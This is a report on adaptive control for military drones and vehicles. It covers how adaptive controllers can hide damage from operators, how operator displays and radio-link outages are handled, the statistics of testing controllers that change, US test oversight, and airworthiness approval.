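Interventions are hard partly because the controller compensates well. Suppose the example vehicle must hold a steady deviation of 0.2 while its actuator slowly wears out, with the actuator's effectiveness b falling by 0.01 a minute from a healthy value of 1. An ideal adaptive controller holds the deviation at 0.2 by using more and more of the actuator's range, while the original fixed control law lets the vehicle drift outwards.

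| Minutes | Effectiveness b | Deviation with the fixed law | Deviation with the adaptive controller | Share of the actuator's range that the adaptive controller uses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 20% |
| 30 | 0.7 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 29% |
| 50 | 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 40% |
| 60 | 0.4 | Lost | 0.20 | 50% |
| 70 | 0.3 | Lost | 0.20 | 67% |
| 80 | 0.2 | Lost | 0.20 | 100% |

The adaptive controller keeps the vehicle going for 80 minutes, compared with 53 for the fixed control law. But the fixed law's error passes 10% after about 15 minutes, so an attentive operator has another 38 minutes to bring the vehicle home. With the adaptive controller, the motion looks perfect until the actuator reaches its limit. By then the vehicle is on the edge of being unrecoverable, and an operator who takes over has no margin left.

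The operator could also lose the vehicle sooner by giving an ordinary command. After an hour, an order to move to 0.4 would take it to the edge, although it could have carried out the same order easily at the start.

The values in the last column could be used to give the operator the missing warning. An alarm set at half of the actuator's range would sound after 60 minutes, with 20 minutes left. Because the effort rises slowly at first and then quickly, the operator needs to see its trend and the estimated time remaining as well as its current value.

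The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in 1983 in "Ironies of Automation", an article about industrial plants and aircraft. She warned that automatic control can hide a failure by counteracting its effects until the problem is beyond control, and argued that automatic systems should fail obviously. She also argued that designers automate the tasks they understand and leave the rest to the operator, who therefore gets the hardest cases with the least practice. The US nuclear regulator, the NRC, lists loss of situation awareness (knowing what is going on), complacency and fading manual skills as similar problems in highly automated systems.

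Conventional autopilots have masked problems in this way. In February 1985 a China Airlines Boeing 747 lost power in its outer right engine at 41,000 feet over the Pacific. The autopilot worked against the resulting roll but couldn't use the rudder, and it reached its limit while the crew were dealing with the engine and the falling airspeed. When the captain disconnected it, the aircraft rolled over and dived, and he regained control only at about 9,500 feet. US investigators listed his over-reliance on the autopilot as a contributing cause.

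In January 1997, ice built up on the wings of Comair Flight 3272 near Detroit. As the aircraft rolled left, the autopilot turned the controls to the right, then disconnected automatically when the bank became too steep. The aircraft went out of control within seconds, too low for the crew to recover, and all 29 people aboard died.

Neither autopilot could learn, and an adaptive controller could hide damage for longer because it can compensate for more of it. Designers can limit this danger by warning the operator while the vehicle still has plenty of control authority, or by leaving a small part of the error uncorrected so that the vehicle feels different to fly. For sudden damage, an automatic backup is usually better than handing control to an operator who was just looking at another screen.

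An early warning also lets the operator choose when to act. In *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, Vogl, Atchley and colleagues (2025) studied 24 US Army aviators doing several computer tasks at once. Software estimated their workload and could take over some of the work, either automatically or only with the aviator's consent. When consent was required, the aviators understood the situation better, relied on the automation more appropriately and spent less time checking it. This evidence is indirect for damaged vehicles, where software may have to give work back to the person, but it favours warning operators early enough to leave them a choice.

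### Aurora's boat trial

The most direct published comparison of human and adaptive control comes from tests on boats. In late 2025 Aurora Flight Sciences, a Boeing company, tested its FALCON software with two MIT laboratories as part of DARPA's LINC programme. An uncrewed boat 1.5 metres long had to hold its position beside a 5-metre one, as ships do when taking on supplies at sea. The team introduced wind loads, thruster failures and simulated Venturi effects, in which water speeding up between two hulls draws them together.

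The team tested three arrangements, in which the person steered without help, steered while the software compensated for the hazards (AI-assisted), or set values such as speed and position and left the steering to the software (AI-guided). Aurora measured the share of time the boat spent in a safe zone beside the larger vessel and how long it took to recover from each hazard. In its own account, Aurora gives the recovery figure only for the guided mode. The figure for the assisted mode comes from Unmanned Systems Technology, a trade website.

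| Mode | Time in the safe zone | Recovery time compared with manual control |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | 63% | – |
| AI-assisted | 82% | 34% shorter |
| AI-guided | 94% | 61% shorter |

Time outside the safe zone fell from 37% to 18% with assistance and to 6% with guidance. That is a large improvement, but at 6% a boat still spends more than three and a half minutes of every hour outside the zone.

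Aurora refers only to "a human operator" and doesn't give the number of operators or test runs. If one person did all the driving, the results would depend heavily on that person's skill and on the order of the runs. NASA's pilot A rated the same fault two points better on his second attempt, with no help from software.

The trial also did not include an ordinary autopilot that holds position without adapting, which might beat a person with a joystick. *Safe Autonomy for Uncrewed Surface Vehicles Using Adaptive Control and Reachability Analysis* (2024) tested three automatic controllers on a small boat whose left thruster delivered only half of the commanded force. The average heading error was 27.7 degrees with a basic fixed controller, 17.6 degrees with model reference adaptive control and 17.5 degrees with a more sophisticated fixed controller. The adaptive controller had the smallest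 speed error of the three, but by only 0.02 metres a second. Some of Aurora's improvement may therefore come from automatic steering in general, not from adaptation.

Aurora's results don't show whether the operator could have supervised another boat, either. Olsen and Goodrich suggest giving people a second task, such as mental arithmetic, and measuring how much of it they complete. This would be easy to add to a boat trial and would test the claim about reduced supervision much more directly than time in a safe zone does. Wylie (2024), in *Vehicle Control*, lists greater operator trust as another benefit of the software, but Aurora's published results include no measure of trust.

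### What the operator should be told

DARPA illustrates the need for better displays with the container ship that blocked the Suez Canal. In DARPA's account, the pilot sped up to keep steering control in a strong crosswind, and the flow of water around the hull pulled the ship to one side. The pull then switched sides mid-channel, the pilot's corrections fell out of step with the ship's movements, and the ship ran aground. The bridge displays did not show what correction would work.

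Ordinary displays work poorly in such cases because their designers decide in advance what they will show. Many diagnostic displays are also designed for repair, so the operator has to work out from a fault code how to steer. DARPA wanted LINC to show the operator which actions would stay within the vehicle's new limits. DARPA gives the example of a message that turning the steering wheel by 90 degrees will produce a controllable turn. The software would also continuously report how well it understood the situation.

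For a drone with damaged roll control, the display could answer three questions.

| Question | Example of an answer |
|---|---|
| What changed? | Since 14:05, the right aileron has had about half its normal effect. |
| What can the drone still do? | It can bank up to 15 degrees. At its present speed, it needs a radius of 950 metres to circle. |
| How sure is the software? | The aileron has between 40% and 60% of its normal effect, based on the last two turns. A faulty sensor could also explain the readings. |

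The limits on the display, like a run-time monitor's threshold, should come from the cautious end of the estimate. The reported certainty should also fall during a long straight leg, because steady commands give the software little data about what the vehicle can do. Just after sudden damage, the software may have detected only that something is wrong, and it should report that it is still learning.

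DARPA notes that operators begin to lose confidence in guidance that keeps changing. One solution is to show a tighter limit immediately but relax a limit only when the evidence for doing so has held for some time.

More explanation does not necessarily help. In Vogl and colleagues' experiment, displays that showed the automation's state and its reasons increased the aviators' workload. With plainer displays, the aviators were better at understanding the situation and anticipating what would happen next. Vogl and colleagues recommend plain displays by default, with explanations available on request. This result supports leaving out long explanations, but it does not justify hiding a limit on how steeply a damaged aircraft can bank, because the displays explained why software was taking over a task, not what a damaged aircraft could still do.

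Testing the display requires checking whether operators understand it, as well as asking whether they like it. Norton, Steinfeld and Yanco (2022) propose separate measures for how well a robot assesses its own abilities, how well it communicates that assessment, and how well the person understands it. A test team could impose a fault, pause the exercise and ask the operator how steeply the drone can safely bank. If the answer is wrong, the team can check whether the software's estimate was wrong, the display was unclear or the operator misread it.

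### When the radio link fails

An operator cannot supervise a vehicle while the radio link is down, so the vehicle's neglect time has to be longer than the outage. Suppose outages last 5 minutes on average and vary at random, and each begins just after the operator has attended to the vehicle. A neglect time of 4 minutes is too short for 45% of outages, while one of 8 minutes is too short for only 20%. Better control software can therefore help with short outages even if it does not let one person supervise more vehicles.

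For longer outages, operators can load a contingency plan in advance, such as a route home. Cummings and Mitchell note that most vehicles can follow such a plan, though the mission is likely to suffer. A plan written for an undamaged drone may be impossible for a damaged one. At 50 metres a second, an undamaged drone can fly a waiting circle with a radius of 500 metres, but the damaged drone in the table above needs a radius of 950 metres. If the guidance software keeps commanding the tighter circle, the damaged drone will drift out of its assigned area or exceed its safe bank angle.

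The adaptive controller has to send the new limits to both the route-planning software and the operator's screen. DARPA allowed for this by defining the operator as either a human or an autonomous controller, and by asking for a common software interface to carry the learned model and its limits. The planning software can then choose a wider circle or a closer landing site, or end the flight early.

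While the communications link to the drone is down, nobody can authorise the use of a weapon. When the link returns, the operator needs a short account of what happened, because the control law may have changed a good deal since the last contact. Without this account, the operator's first command could be one that the drone no longer has the control authority to carry out.

### One pilot directing several combat drones

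The US Air Force and Navy are developing Collaborative Combat Aircraft, drones that fly with crewed fighters and take directions from their crews. In 2023 Frank Kendall, then Secretary of the Air Force, used two drones per fighter as a planning assumption.

Southern Maryland News Net's *U.S. Navy Demonstrates AI-Enabled Autonomy for Future Collaborative Combat Aircraft* describes a test off California on 11 December 2025. Two jet-powered target drones flew using Hivemind, software made by the company Shield AI. A virtual F/A-18 directed them to defend patrol areas, and they responded when two simulated enemy aircraft approached. A Navy official called it the first such flight of a fully autonomous aircraft on a mission beyond the remote operator's sight. Because the F/A-18 was virtual, nobody was flying a real fighter while directing the drones. The Navy's account doesn't mention damage or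 lost communication links.

The Navy is also working on connecting crewed and uncrewed aircraft. Comoglio (2026), in *Boeing MQ-25A Stingray MUM-T Software Demo Over Link 16*, reports that Boeing and the Navy demonstrated teaming software for the MQ-25A, a carrier-based tanker drone, at an Air Force base in Florida. The demonstration used Link 16, a military data network.

These projects mostly concern mission autonomy, and that software can also change during a flight. Janes reports that Northrop Grumman switched an aircraft in flight from its own mission software to two other companies' products and back. A pilot directing such a drone may need to know which program is running as well as the airframe's condition, because two programs might respond differently to the same order.

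A fighter pilot has much less attention to spare than an operator on the ground. If flying the fighter takes half of the pilot's time, the 70% limit leaves 20% for the drones. A drone that runs alone for 4 minutes and then needs 1 minute of attention uses all of that 20%. The pilot can manage two such drones only if each can fly alone for nine times as long as it takes to direct, for example with a 10-second order after every 90 seconds alone.

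A damaged drone that needs 3 minutes of help after every 8 minutes alone would take 27% of the pilot's time, more than the total allowed for drones. The pilot could help it only by neglecting the fighter or the other drone. The damaged drone would therefore have to return home without the pilot's help or be handed over to an operator on the ground, who would need the same information about its limits and a working link to the drone.

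## Testing a controller that does not stay the same

An operator can watch several vehicles only if the controller in each one recovers from most faults and rarely causes trouble of its own. Testers therefore need to estimate s, the share of repairable faults from which the software saves the vehicle, and c, the losses that the software causes. They can measure s with deliberate experiments in a reasonable time, but measuring c usually takes far more hours than a test programme has. Online adaptation complicates both measurements because the controller may change during a test.

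### The stages of testing

Testers normally begin with cheap, safe methods and move towards expensive, realistic ones.

| Stage | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Analysis | Stability, safe gain limits and the recoverable set, for the equations as written | Anything missing from the equations |
| Simulation with injected faults | Recovery over thousands of combinations of fault, speed, load and weather | Whether the simulator matches the vehicle |
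| Hardware in the loop | Delays, memory limits and actuator limits of the real equipment | Real air, ground and structural loads |
| Restricted trials | Behaviour of the real vehicle with mild faults and someone ready to take over | Severe faults and long periods alone |
| Gradual widening of limits | How the margins shrink as speed, load or fault size increases | Conditions beyond the last step |
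| Operational trials | Whether ordinary crews can complete missions with it | Rare failures |

In a hardware-in-the-loop test, the vehicle's real computer runs the controller, often with real actuators attached, while a simulator supplies the sensor readings. This can reveal problems that a pure simulation misses. If a simulation of the vehicle from earlier sections, x′ = x + bu, assumes that orders take 0.05 seconds to act, the healthy vehicle is stable for feedback gains down to about −31. If the real computer and actuator take 0.2 seconds, the limit is about −7.2. A sensor fault that drives the gain to −12 would then appear stable in the simulation but cause a growing oscillation on the test bench.

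During restricted trials, the team tests mild faults over empty ground and keeps a simple way to switch the controller off. It then raises one limit at a time, comparing the measured response with the prediction before raising the next. The engineers return to the simulator if the two do not match or if the software changes significantly.

CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, recommends that the Pentagon broaden its test-safety rules for uncrewed vehicles, because losing one may be expensive but does not put lives at risk in the same way as losing a crewed one. Testers could then impose larger faults than NASA could risk with pilots aboard.

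In operational trials, the soldiers who will use the vehicle operate it with their normal workload, maintenance and radios. Testers can then find out how long operators take to notice that a vehicle is damaged and whether they understand its new limits. These trials cost more per run than any other stage, so testers can't do enough runs to find rare failures.

### How many clean hours and successful runs

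Suppose a fleet operates for n hours without a single loss caused by the software. If such losses arrive at a constant average rate λ, the chance of this clean record is

e^(−λn)

A fleet with a loss rate of about 3/n per hour has a 5% chance of flying n hours without a loss, so n hours without a loss put the upper limit on the rate at about 3/n with 95% confidence. To show that the rate is below 1 per 100,000 hours, the fleet must fly about 300,000 hours without a loss. One loss during the test raises the requirement to about 474,000 hours.

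Ten test drones that each fly 1,000 hours a year would need 30 years to reach 300,000 flight hours. The whole Reaper fleet could fly that many in about a year, but only if the military first installed the software on every aircraft.

Testing recovery from an injected fault takes far fewer runs, because testers cause the fault instead of waiting for it. If the true chance of recovery is p, the chance of n recoveries in a row is pⁿ. For p = 90%, this falls below 5% at n = 29. A controller that recovers from the same fault 29 times in a row has therefore shown a recovery rate of at least 90%, with 95% confidence. For the same result, testers need 46 runs in total if the controller fails once and 61 if it fails twice.

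The number of test runs grows quickly with more than one fault. With 20 faults in 10 conditions, such as different speeds, loads and winds, there are 200 combinations, and 29 runs of each make 5,800. The 20 faults can also occur in 190 pairs, and testing every pair in every condition takes another 55,100 runs. Engineers can do this many runs overnight in a simulator but not in flight tests.

Such a plan is also very strict. A controller that recovers 99% of the time would fail about 58 times in 5,800 runs. It would need to recover about 99.99% of the time to have an even chance of passing every combination. Testers therefore have to decide beforehand how many failures they will accept and which combinations matter most.

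Testers could instead draw 29 runs at random from all 200 combinations. If the controller recovers every time, they can be about 95% confident that its average recovery rate is at least 90%, which may be all a fleet manager wants to know. But if one of the combinations is always fatal, the 29 runs have an 86% chance of missing it.

### When the runs aren't identical

All of this arithmetic assumes that every run has the same chance of success and doesn't affect the next one. A frozen controller nearly meets this assumption if the vehicle and the weather stay the same.

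An adaptive controller can carry changes from one trial into the next, so repeated trials may not be independent. Suppose the testers halve the actuator's effectiveness in the example vehicle, and the controller moves its feedback gain from −3 to −6 just in time. They restore the actuator without resetting the software, then repeat the fault. The controller now starts with the gain it needs, so the second trial doesn't test whether it can adapt. If the team records 29 successes this way, only the first shows the controller adapting to the fault.

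When runs resemble one another, they contain less information than their number suggests. A standard approximation for the equivalent number of independent runs is

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

where ρ is the correlation between any two runs. If 29 runs on one vehicle have a correlation of only 0.1, they are worth about 7.6 independent runs. A perfect record then shows a recovery rate of at least 68%, well short of 90%. Testing 29 vehicles once each would be much better evidence than testing one vehicle 29 times, if the vehicles have been used in different ways.

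Resetting the software before each run solves part of the problem, but it only shows how a new vehicle handles a fault. In service, a fault may occur after an hour of steady cruising, during which the gains have drifted, or soon after a faulty sensor has pushed them the wrong way. The vehicle's history is therefore another test condition. Testing four typical histories would raise the number of runs from 5,800 to 23,200.

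One can reasonably argue that an adaptive controller doesn't really change, because its update law is fixed code and its gains are just numbers in memory, like a fuel reading. Ordinary statistics would then still apply, as long as testers draw the starting numbers from the range that vehicles have in service. This argument works well for the GVR-Bot, with its four correction factors, and even better for Kim and colleagues' quadrotor policy, with its one second of history. It is much less convincing for a network with long-term memory that can add nodes, because nobody can list the states such a network might reach.

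### Searching for failures and stopping early

Random tests are a poor way to find rare failures. If a controller fails in one in 10,000 possible conditions, 5,800 random simulator runs have a 56% chance of missing the problem. An automated search can do better by using the result of each run to choose the next. If a gust brings the vehicle close to the edge of its recoverable set, the search next tries a slightly stronger gust, or the same gust half a second later.

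In 2015 Ritchie Lee, Mykel Kochenderfer and colleagues applied a method of this kind, called adaptive stress testing, to a collision-avoidance system for aircraft. Their program looked for the most probable sequences of events that ended in a near-collision, which gave engineers realistic failures to study.

The simplest search looks for the boundary between faults the vehicle can recover from and faults it can't. To find how much effectiveness an actuator must keep, the program first tries a 50% loss, then a larger loss if the vehicle recovers or a smaller one if it doesn't. Seven runs locate the boundary to within 1%. This works only if milder faults are always easier to handle, which isn't guaranteed with an adaptive controller. When pilot B flew the NF-15B, the aircraft oscillated in roll with the tail surface frozen at its steady-flight position and at two degrees away from it, but not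 at four. A search that began at four degrees would have moved on to larger angles and missed both oscillations.

Testers also cannot read a failure rate directly from a search designed to find failures. They have to weight each failure by how likely its conditions are. If the program produces severe gusts 100 times as often as they occur in nature, a failure in one of those gusts counts as a hundredth of a failure.

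Sequential designs save runs by letting testers stop as soon as the evidence is clear. The statistician Abraham Wald developed the basic method for US war production in the 1940s. Suppose a recovery rate of 97% is good, 85% is unacceptable, and the testers accept a 5% risk of rejecting a good controller and a 5% risk of passing a bad one. A conventional plan needs 59 runs and allows four failures. Under Wald's rule, the controller passes after 23 successes in a row, and each failure adds about 12 successes to the requirement. Testers reject it if two of the first four runs fail, or three of the first 17. On average, they reach a decision after about 35 runs for a good controller and about 25 for a bad one.

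Testers must set the stopping rule before they start. A team that instead checks the results every few runs and stops when they look good will approve too many bad controllers. The rule also assumes identical runs, so it needs the same resets and varied histories as a fixed plan.

### Butler and Finelli's objection

Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA's Langley Research Center argued in 1993 that nobody can measure the reliability of life-critical software by testing it. They were considering failure rates such as one in a billion hours, a common target for the most critical airliner systems. By the arithmetic above, demonstrating that rate takes 3 billion hours of testing without a failure, which is about 340,000 years on one computer or 340 years on a thousand.

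Butler and Finelli also considered two ways to shorten the test. Engineers can record how the failure rate falls as they remove errors, and extrapolate the trend. Butler and Finelli argued that the extrapolation would have to reach so far beyond the data that the test would still take far too long. Alternatively, separate teams can write several versions of the program and have the versions vote on the output. The calculated reliability then depends on how often the versions fail together, and measuring such a rare event would take as many hours as the original test.

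The same year, Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion with a different argument. They showed that if testers have no other evidence, a program that has run for a certain time without failure has only about an even chance of running that long again without failure. After 300,000 hours without failure, for example, it would have about an even chance of completing another 300,000.

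A military drone doesn't need an airliner's reliability. If the requirement is 1 loss per 100,000 hours, the testing needed falls by a factor of 10,000, which makes it very expensive rather than impossible. For a small ground robot that fails every few hours anyway, testing can show within months whether it meets its reliability requirement. For a large drone, testers still can't complete enough hours before the aircraft enters service.

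Engineers can also collect hours in simulators. A thousand computers running at normal speed can complete 300,000 simulated flight hours in 12 and a half days. But those hours don't test the controller against effects that the simulator leaves out. If engineers think there is a 5% chance that the simulator lacks something important, running it more won't reduce that chance.

The most promising answer for adaptive control uses a simple monitor of the kind described under run-time assurance. In 2012 Littlewood and John Rushby analysed systems that pair a complex channel with one so simple that it may have no flaws. Under certain assumptions, the chance that both fail is no more than the chance that the complex channel fails multiplied by the chance that the simple one has any flaw. Suppose the adaptive controller makes at most one dangerous error per 1,000 hours, and there is at most a 1% chance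 that the monitor and its backup have any flaw. The combined rate is then at most 1 per 100,000 hours, and testers need to run the adaptive controller for about 3,000 hours without a dangerous error, instead of 300,000.

The 1% is hardest to support when the vehicle is damaged. Engineers can back it with proofs for a healthy vehicle, but damage can make the monitor's threshold wrong, as the earlier examples showed. The shorter test is therefore easiest to justify for errors on a healthy vehicle, which make up most of c because vehicles spend nearly all of their hours undamaged.

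### Learned agents on the X-62A

The X-62A flights show how testers can handle learned software that changes often. DARPA and the US Air Force Test Pilot School used this modified F-16 to test agents, which are programs that had learned air combat in simulators and chose the aircraft's manoeuvres. Between December 2022 and September 2023 the team made 21 test flights and, by DARPA's count, changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software, an average of nearly 5,000 lines per flight.

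Engineers made these changes on the ground, and pilots aboard could switch the agents off. After the first flights, DARPA's programme manager reported no major problems but some differences from the simulator, which he had expected. The team revised the software based on what it had learned and flew again. It progressed from defensive to offensive manoeuvres, and then to nose-to-nose passes against a crewed F-16, in which the two aircraft came within 2,000 feet at up to 1,200 miles an hour. DARPA didn't disclose who won the dogfights, but the safety pilots didn't have to take over in any of them.

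If all the versions are treated as one product, 21 flights without an accident show that the risk of an accident was below about 13% per flight. If each flight had a new version and the earlier flights are disregarded, one safe flight rules out only a risk above 95%. The upper limit that the flights support is between these two figures and depends on how much each change affected.

Engineers usually deal with changes to a controller through regression testing. After every change, they run the new version through all the earlier simulated scenarios and compare the results, then repeat in the air only the tests that the change could have affected. With learned software it is hard to say which tests those are, because retraining on one kind of manoeuvre can alter the agent's behaviour in another. Testers can still check each new version on the ground before it flies, unless the controller adapts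 during flight. In that case, the checks have to happen in flight too, using a run-time monitor and limits on the controller's gains.

### Current US guidance for testers

The US Defense Department distinguishes developmental testing, which engineers use to find and fix problems, from operational testing, which assesses whether typical users can carry out missions with the system. The department's manuals set out what testers must do and its guidebooks explain how, according to CSIAC (2025), one of its technical information centres. Armed vehicles are also subject to a separate directive with its own rule on re-testing changed software.

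The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101*, in force since December 2024, is the main document for operational tests. It requires testers to keep pace with changes to an AI model, continue testing after the system enters service, and record any unexpected behaviour that emerges as the system learns from data in use. It also calls for an independent set of test data that the developers never see and that includes examples unlike those used in training. The natural equivalent for a control law would be a secret list of faults, drawn up by people who didn't build the controller.

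The manual covers neural networks and other adaptive software that lets a system make its own decisions. It concentrates on supervised learning, in which a model learns from examples with known answers, and excludes reinforcement learning until test procedures for it mature. It therefore doesn't cover a frozen policy like Kim and colleagues', even though such a policy's behaviour is easier to repeat than that of a controller that adapts online. It is debatable whether the manual covers an L1 controller, which adapts but makes few decisions of its own.

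For the earlier stages, testers have two Department of Defense guidebooks, *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) and a companion volume for machines that act physically, *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025). The second lists learning during use as a separate challenge. It notes that when nobody is in continuous control, responsibility for safety shifts from the user to the designer, developer and tester. Its recommended methods include run-time assurance, automated boundary searches, tests on stand-in vehicles and further tests after delivery. It also warns that requirements for autonomous behaviour are often vague or untestable. For example, "The drone shall recover from damage" does not specify the damage, the recovery rate or the confidence required.

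### Fewer people to oversee the tests

Someone has to check that 29 successes came from 29 independent runs. For major US weapons, this has been a job of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, which Congress created in 1983 after scandals over weapons that had failed in use or in tests. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to shrink to 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior leader, according to Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025). He argued that the office's redundant work was slowing weapons delivery. He estimated that the cuts would save $300 million a year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Hegseth Cuts Staff at Pentagon’s Independent Test Office* (2025).

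The size of the cut depends on which earlier staffing figure is used. *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), from Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), lists authorised civilian positions that add up to 89 in May 2025, 30 a month later and 45 in January 2026. Military Times puts the earlier civilian staff at 82. A letter from members of the two armed services committees, published by the Office of Senator Warren (2026), gives 126 positions. On any of these figures, the office lost most of its civilian posts and has since regained some.

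The office also cut the number of weapon programmes on its oversight list from 265 to 173. That leaves 3.8 programmes per authorised civilian post, a modest increase from about 3. GAO reports that the changes streamlined some processes, but the remaining officers told GAO that they had received programmes outside their expertise and that weapons were now more likely to reach troops with undocumented shortfalls. They also lost access to central test data for about two months. These officers have an interest in a larger office, but their complaint about expertise is still serious for adaptive control, because a misleading test can look just like a good one.

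Many new drones may never come before the office. The officers worried that the armed services could use a faster purchasing route, the middle tier of acquisition, to avoid some operational and live-fire tests. According to the Office of Senator Warren, 15 of roughly 110 such efforts were on the oversight list in February 2026. Losing live-fire tests would matter especially for self-repairing control, because the real munitions used in them cause something much closer to combat damage than a control surface frozen by software.

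### Letting combat decide what to buy

The Pentagon now plans to rely more on evidence from use. On 30 September 2026, Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to speed up the adoption of drones and robots, and a team called Project Agincourt to prepare for it. Vincent (2026), in *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that he argued that Ukraine shows the need for a system built to adapt, and that no single type of drone wins wars. Project Agincourt is supposed to link operators directly with engineers and move purchasing decisions closer to the front line.

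Its leaders, Owen West and Max Strasiser, wrote to industry in October that competitions, exercises and combat performance "will determine which systems scale, and which are cut", according to MeriTalk. By the end of November they had set deadlines for the new command. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a plan to nominate a commander by 7 January 2027 and reach an initial capability by 1 October. Such a command needs legislation, but according to the memo, the defense secretary can delegate existing authorities if Congress doesn't act.

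There is a good case for this approach because combat involves real damage, real jamming and tired operators, which no test range reproduces well. Combat can also show how often repairable damage occurs (r in the earlier calculation), which is hard to learn from accident reports. An enemy can change tactics in weeks, so a drone that spends three years in testing may be obsolete by the time it passes.

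Cheap drones flown in large numbers could provide enough data to measure whether adaptive control reduces losses. If ordinary drones failed to return from 20% of their sorties and drones with adaptive control from 15%, units that switched adaptation on at random would need about 900 sorties of each kind for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A large drone force might fly that many in weeks, whereas the invented Reaper-sized fleet needed 11 years. But commanders would have to send out half of the drones with software they might suspect was worse, and some would refuse.

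Without random assignment, combat results are hard to interpret. Commanders may give the newest drones to the best crews or use them for the easiest missions. Engineers usually can't recover the recordings from a drone that doesn't come back, so they may never learn whether a missile, a lost link or the controller brought it down. If they update the software every week, last month's results come from an older version.

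Competitions also introduce a bias, because they reward luck as well as quality. Suppose ten equally good controllers each attempt 20 recoveries, and each attempt has a 50% chance of success. There is a 76% chance that at least one controller succeeds 13 times or more. A buyer who expects that winner to keep succeeding 65% of the time would be overestimating it, because its true success rate is still 50%. A fresh set of runs for the winner alone would correct the estimate with little extra testing.

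Fast purchasing is most dangerous where failures are rare and serious. An exercise of 500 flight hours without a loss is consistent with a rate of 600 losses per 100,000 hours. That rate may be acceptable for a drone that costs a few hundred dollars and flies over empty fields, but not for a large armed aircraft that takes off over a town. The plan would be easier to defend if the new command based its test requirements on the harm a failure could do, relying mainly on combat evidence for cheap vehicles and on long trials for the rest. West and Strasiser write that new systems "will not be declared ready on paper", but their letter gives no date for the start of operational testing.

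## Obtaining airworthiness and safety approval

Before a vehicle enters service, an official must judge that its test results are good enough and sign an approval that sets limits on its use. For an aircraft, this is airworthiness approval, the formal finding that it is safe to fly within those limits. The rules for these approvals are mostly based on the assumption that the software in service will behave like the software the official examined. Online adaptation makes that assumption much harder to defend.

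### Who approves what

Civil regulators don't certify most military aircraft. In the United States each armed service approves its own. The Air Force has a technical airworthiness authority, Naval Air Systems Command issues flight clearances for the Navy, and the Army issues airworthiness releases. Britain has a separate regulator, the Military Aviation Authority. An approval normally specifies the aircraft's hardware and software versions and the conditions in which it may fly. An experimental drone that stays over an empty test range can therefore get a narrow approval with much less evidence than a drone that has to cross a town would need.

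Ground robots have no direct equivalent of airworthiness approval. A programme's engineers list the hazards, system-safety boards or working groups review the list, and an official accepts whatever risk remains. The Army's test command issues a safety release before soldiers operate new equipment in an Army test.

MIL-STD-882E, the Pentagon's system-safety standard, is the common rulebook for this work and also covers aircraft. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, *Autonomy in weapon systems*, calls for designers to follow the standard in both hardware and software.

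Under MIL-STD-882E, engineers rate each hazard by its severity and probability. An event is catastrophic if it could kill someone or cost at least $10 million, so losing a $13 million Reaper qualifies even if nobody is hurt. A programme manager can usually accept a medium or low risk, but only the service's top acquisition official can accept a high one.

If an adaptive controller causes 0.3 losses per 100,000 hours, as in the invented fleet used earlier, and each drone flies 10,000 hours in its life, the software has a 3% chance of destroying any given drone. Under the standard's example probabilities, a catastrophic event is a high risk if its lifetime chance is 0.1% or more. To stay below that threshold, the software would have to cause fewer than 0.01 losses per 100,000 hours, and showing this by testing alone would take about 30 million hours without such a loss. An application for a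 large drone that reports this risk honestly would probably go to the top official, who can weigh the losses the software causes against those it prevents.

### What evidence the standards require

| Document | What it covers | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| MIL-HDBK-516C | US military aircraft, crewed or not | Analysis, simulation, ground tests or flight tests for each criterion that applies |
| MIL-STD-882E | US military systems of all kinds | A risk rating for each hazard, with deeper analysis and testing of software that has more control |
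| DO-178C | Civil airborne software, and some military software | Requirements traced to code and tests, and a record of every version |
| NATO's STANAG 4671 and 4703 | Fixed-wing unmanned aircraft from 150 kilograms to 20 tonnes (4671) and lighter ones (4703) | Proof of safe flight, structure and systems, including the control station and radio link |

MIL-HDBK-516C is a long list of airworthiness criteria. The engineers and the authority choose which apply to a particular aircraft and agree how to show that it meets each one. For the flight controls, this includes showing that the aircraft has adequate stability margins and that a single failure won't make it uncontrollable. NATO's standards serve a similar purpose and make it easier for one member country to accept another's drones.

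DO-178C deals with software errors in more detail. It has five levels, from A for software whose failure could be catastrophic to E for software that doesn't affect safety. At the upper levels, engineers have to link each requirement to a more detailed one, then to the lines of code that implement it, and then to tests of that code. They also have to explain any code that isn't linked to a requirement.

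### Where adaptation conflicts with them

Three features of this evidence cause problems for learning control software: requirements that engineers can trace to code, a fixed configuration, and repeatable behaviour. Which of them cause problems depends on the controller.

Traceability is mainly a problem for neural networks. Engineers write the update law of a model reference or L1 controller and can link every line of it to a requirement, whereas a neural network's weights come from training. *ARP6983 / ED-324* (SAE International and EUROCAE, 2025), a presentation by the two bodies drafting a standard for machine learning in aviation, says that a machine-produced design can't be traced directly to what the system is supposed to do. The European Union's aviation safety agency, EASA (2026), similarly notes in a paper for a conference of Asian and Pacific regulators that a list of requirements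 may not fully describe learned behaviour. Freezing a network's weights doesn't make them easier to trace.

A changing configuration is a problem for any controller that adapts online, with or without a neural network, because two drones with the same approved software version can come to fly differently. Resetting the controller before every flight, similar to the GVR-Bot's reset at start-up, prevents these differences from carrying over to the next flight. If the controller retains what it learns between flights, the version number gradually becomes a poor guide to how the drone flies.

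Repeatability is less of an obstacle than it seems, because an adaptive controller with the same starting gains and sensor readings will normally issue the same commands. Engineers can therefore replay a flight on the bench if they recorded both. They can't repeat the flight itself, because the wind and sensor noise will be different, and those differences also change the gains. EUROCAE's *WG-114*, the web page of the European half of the drafting committee, describes AI systems as fundamentally non-deterministic, which is too strong for the controllers covered here.

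An adaptive control law can satisfy much of DO-178C as written, because its code is fixed and only its gains change. The requirements on the whole aircraft are harder to meet. If MIL-HDBK-516C requires a certain stability margin, the engineers have to show that margin for every gain the software might reach, and for some controllers nobody can list all the possible gains.

### Standards for machine learning in civil aviation

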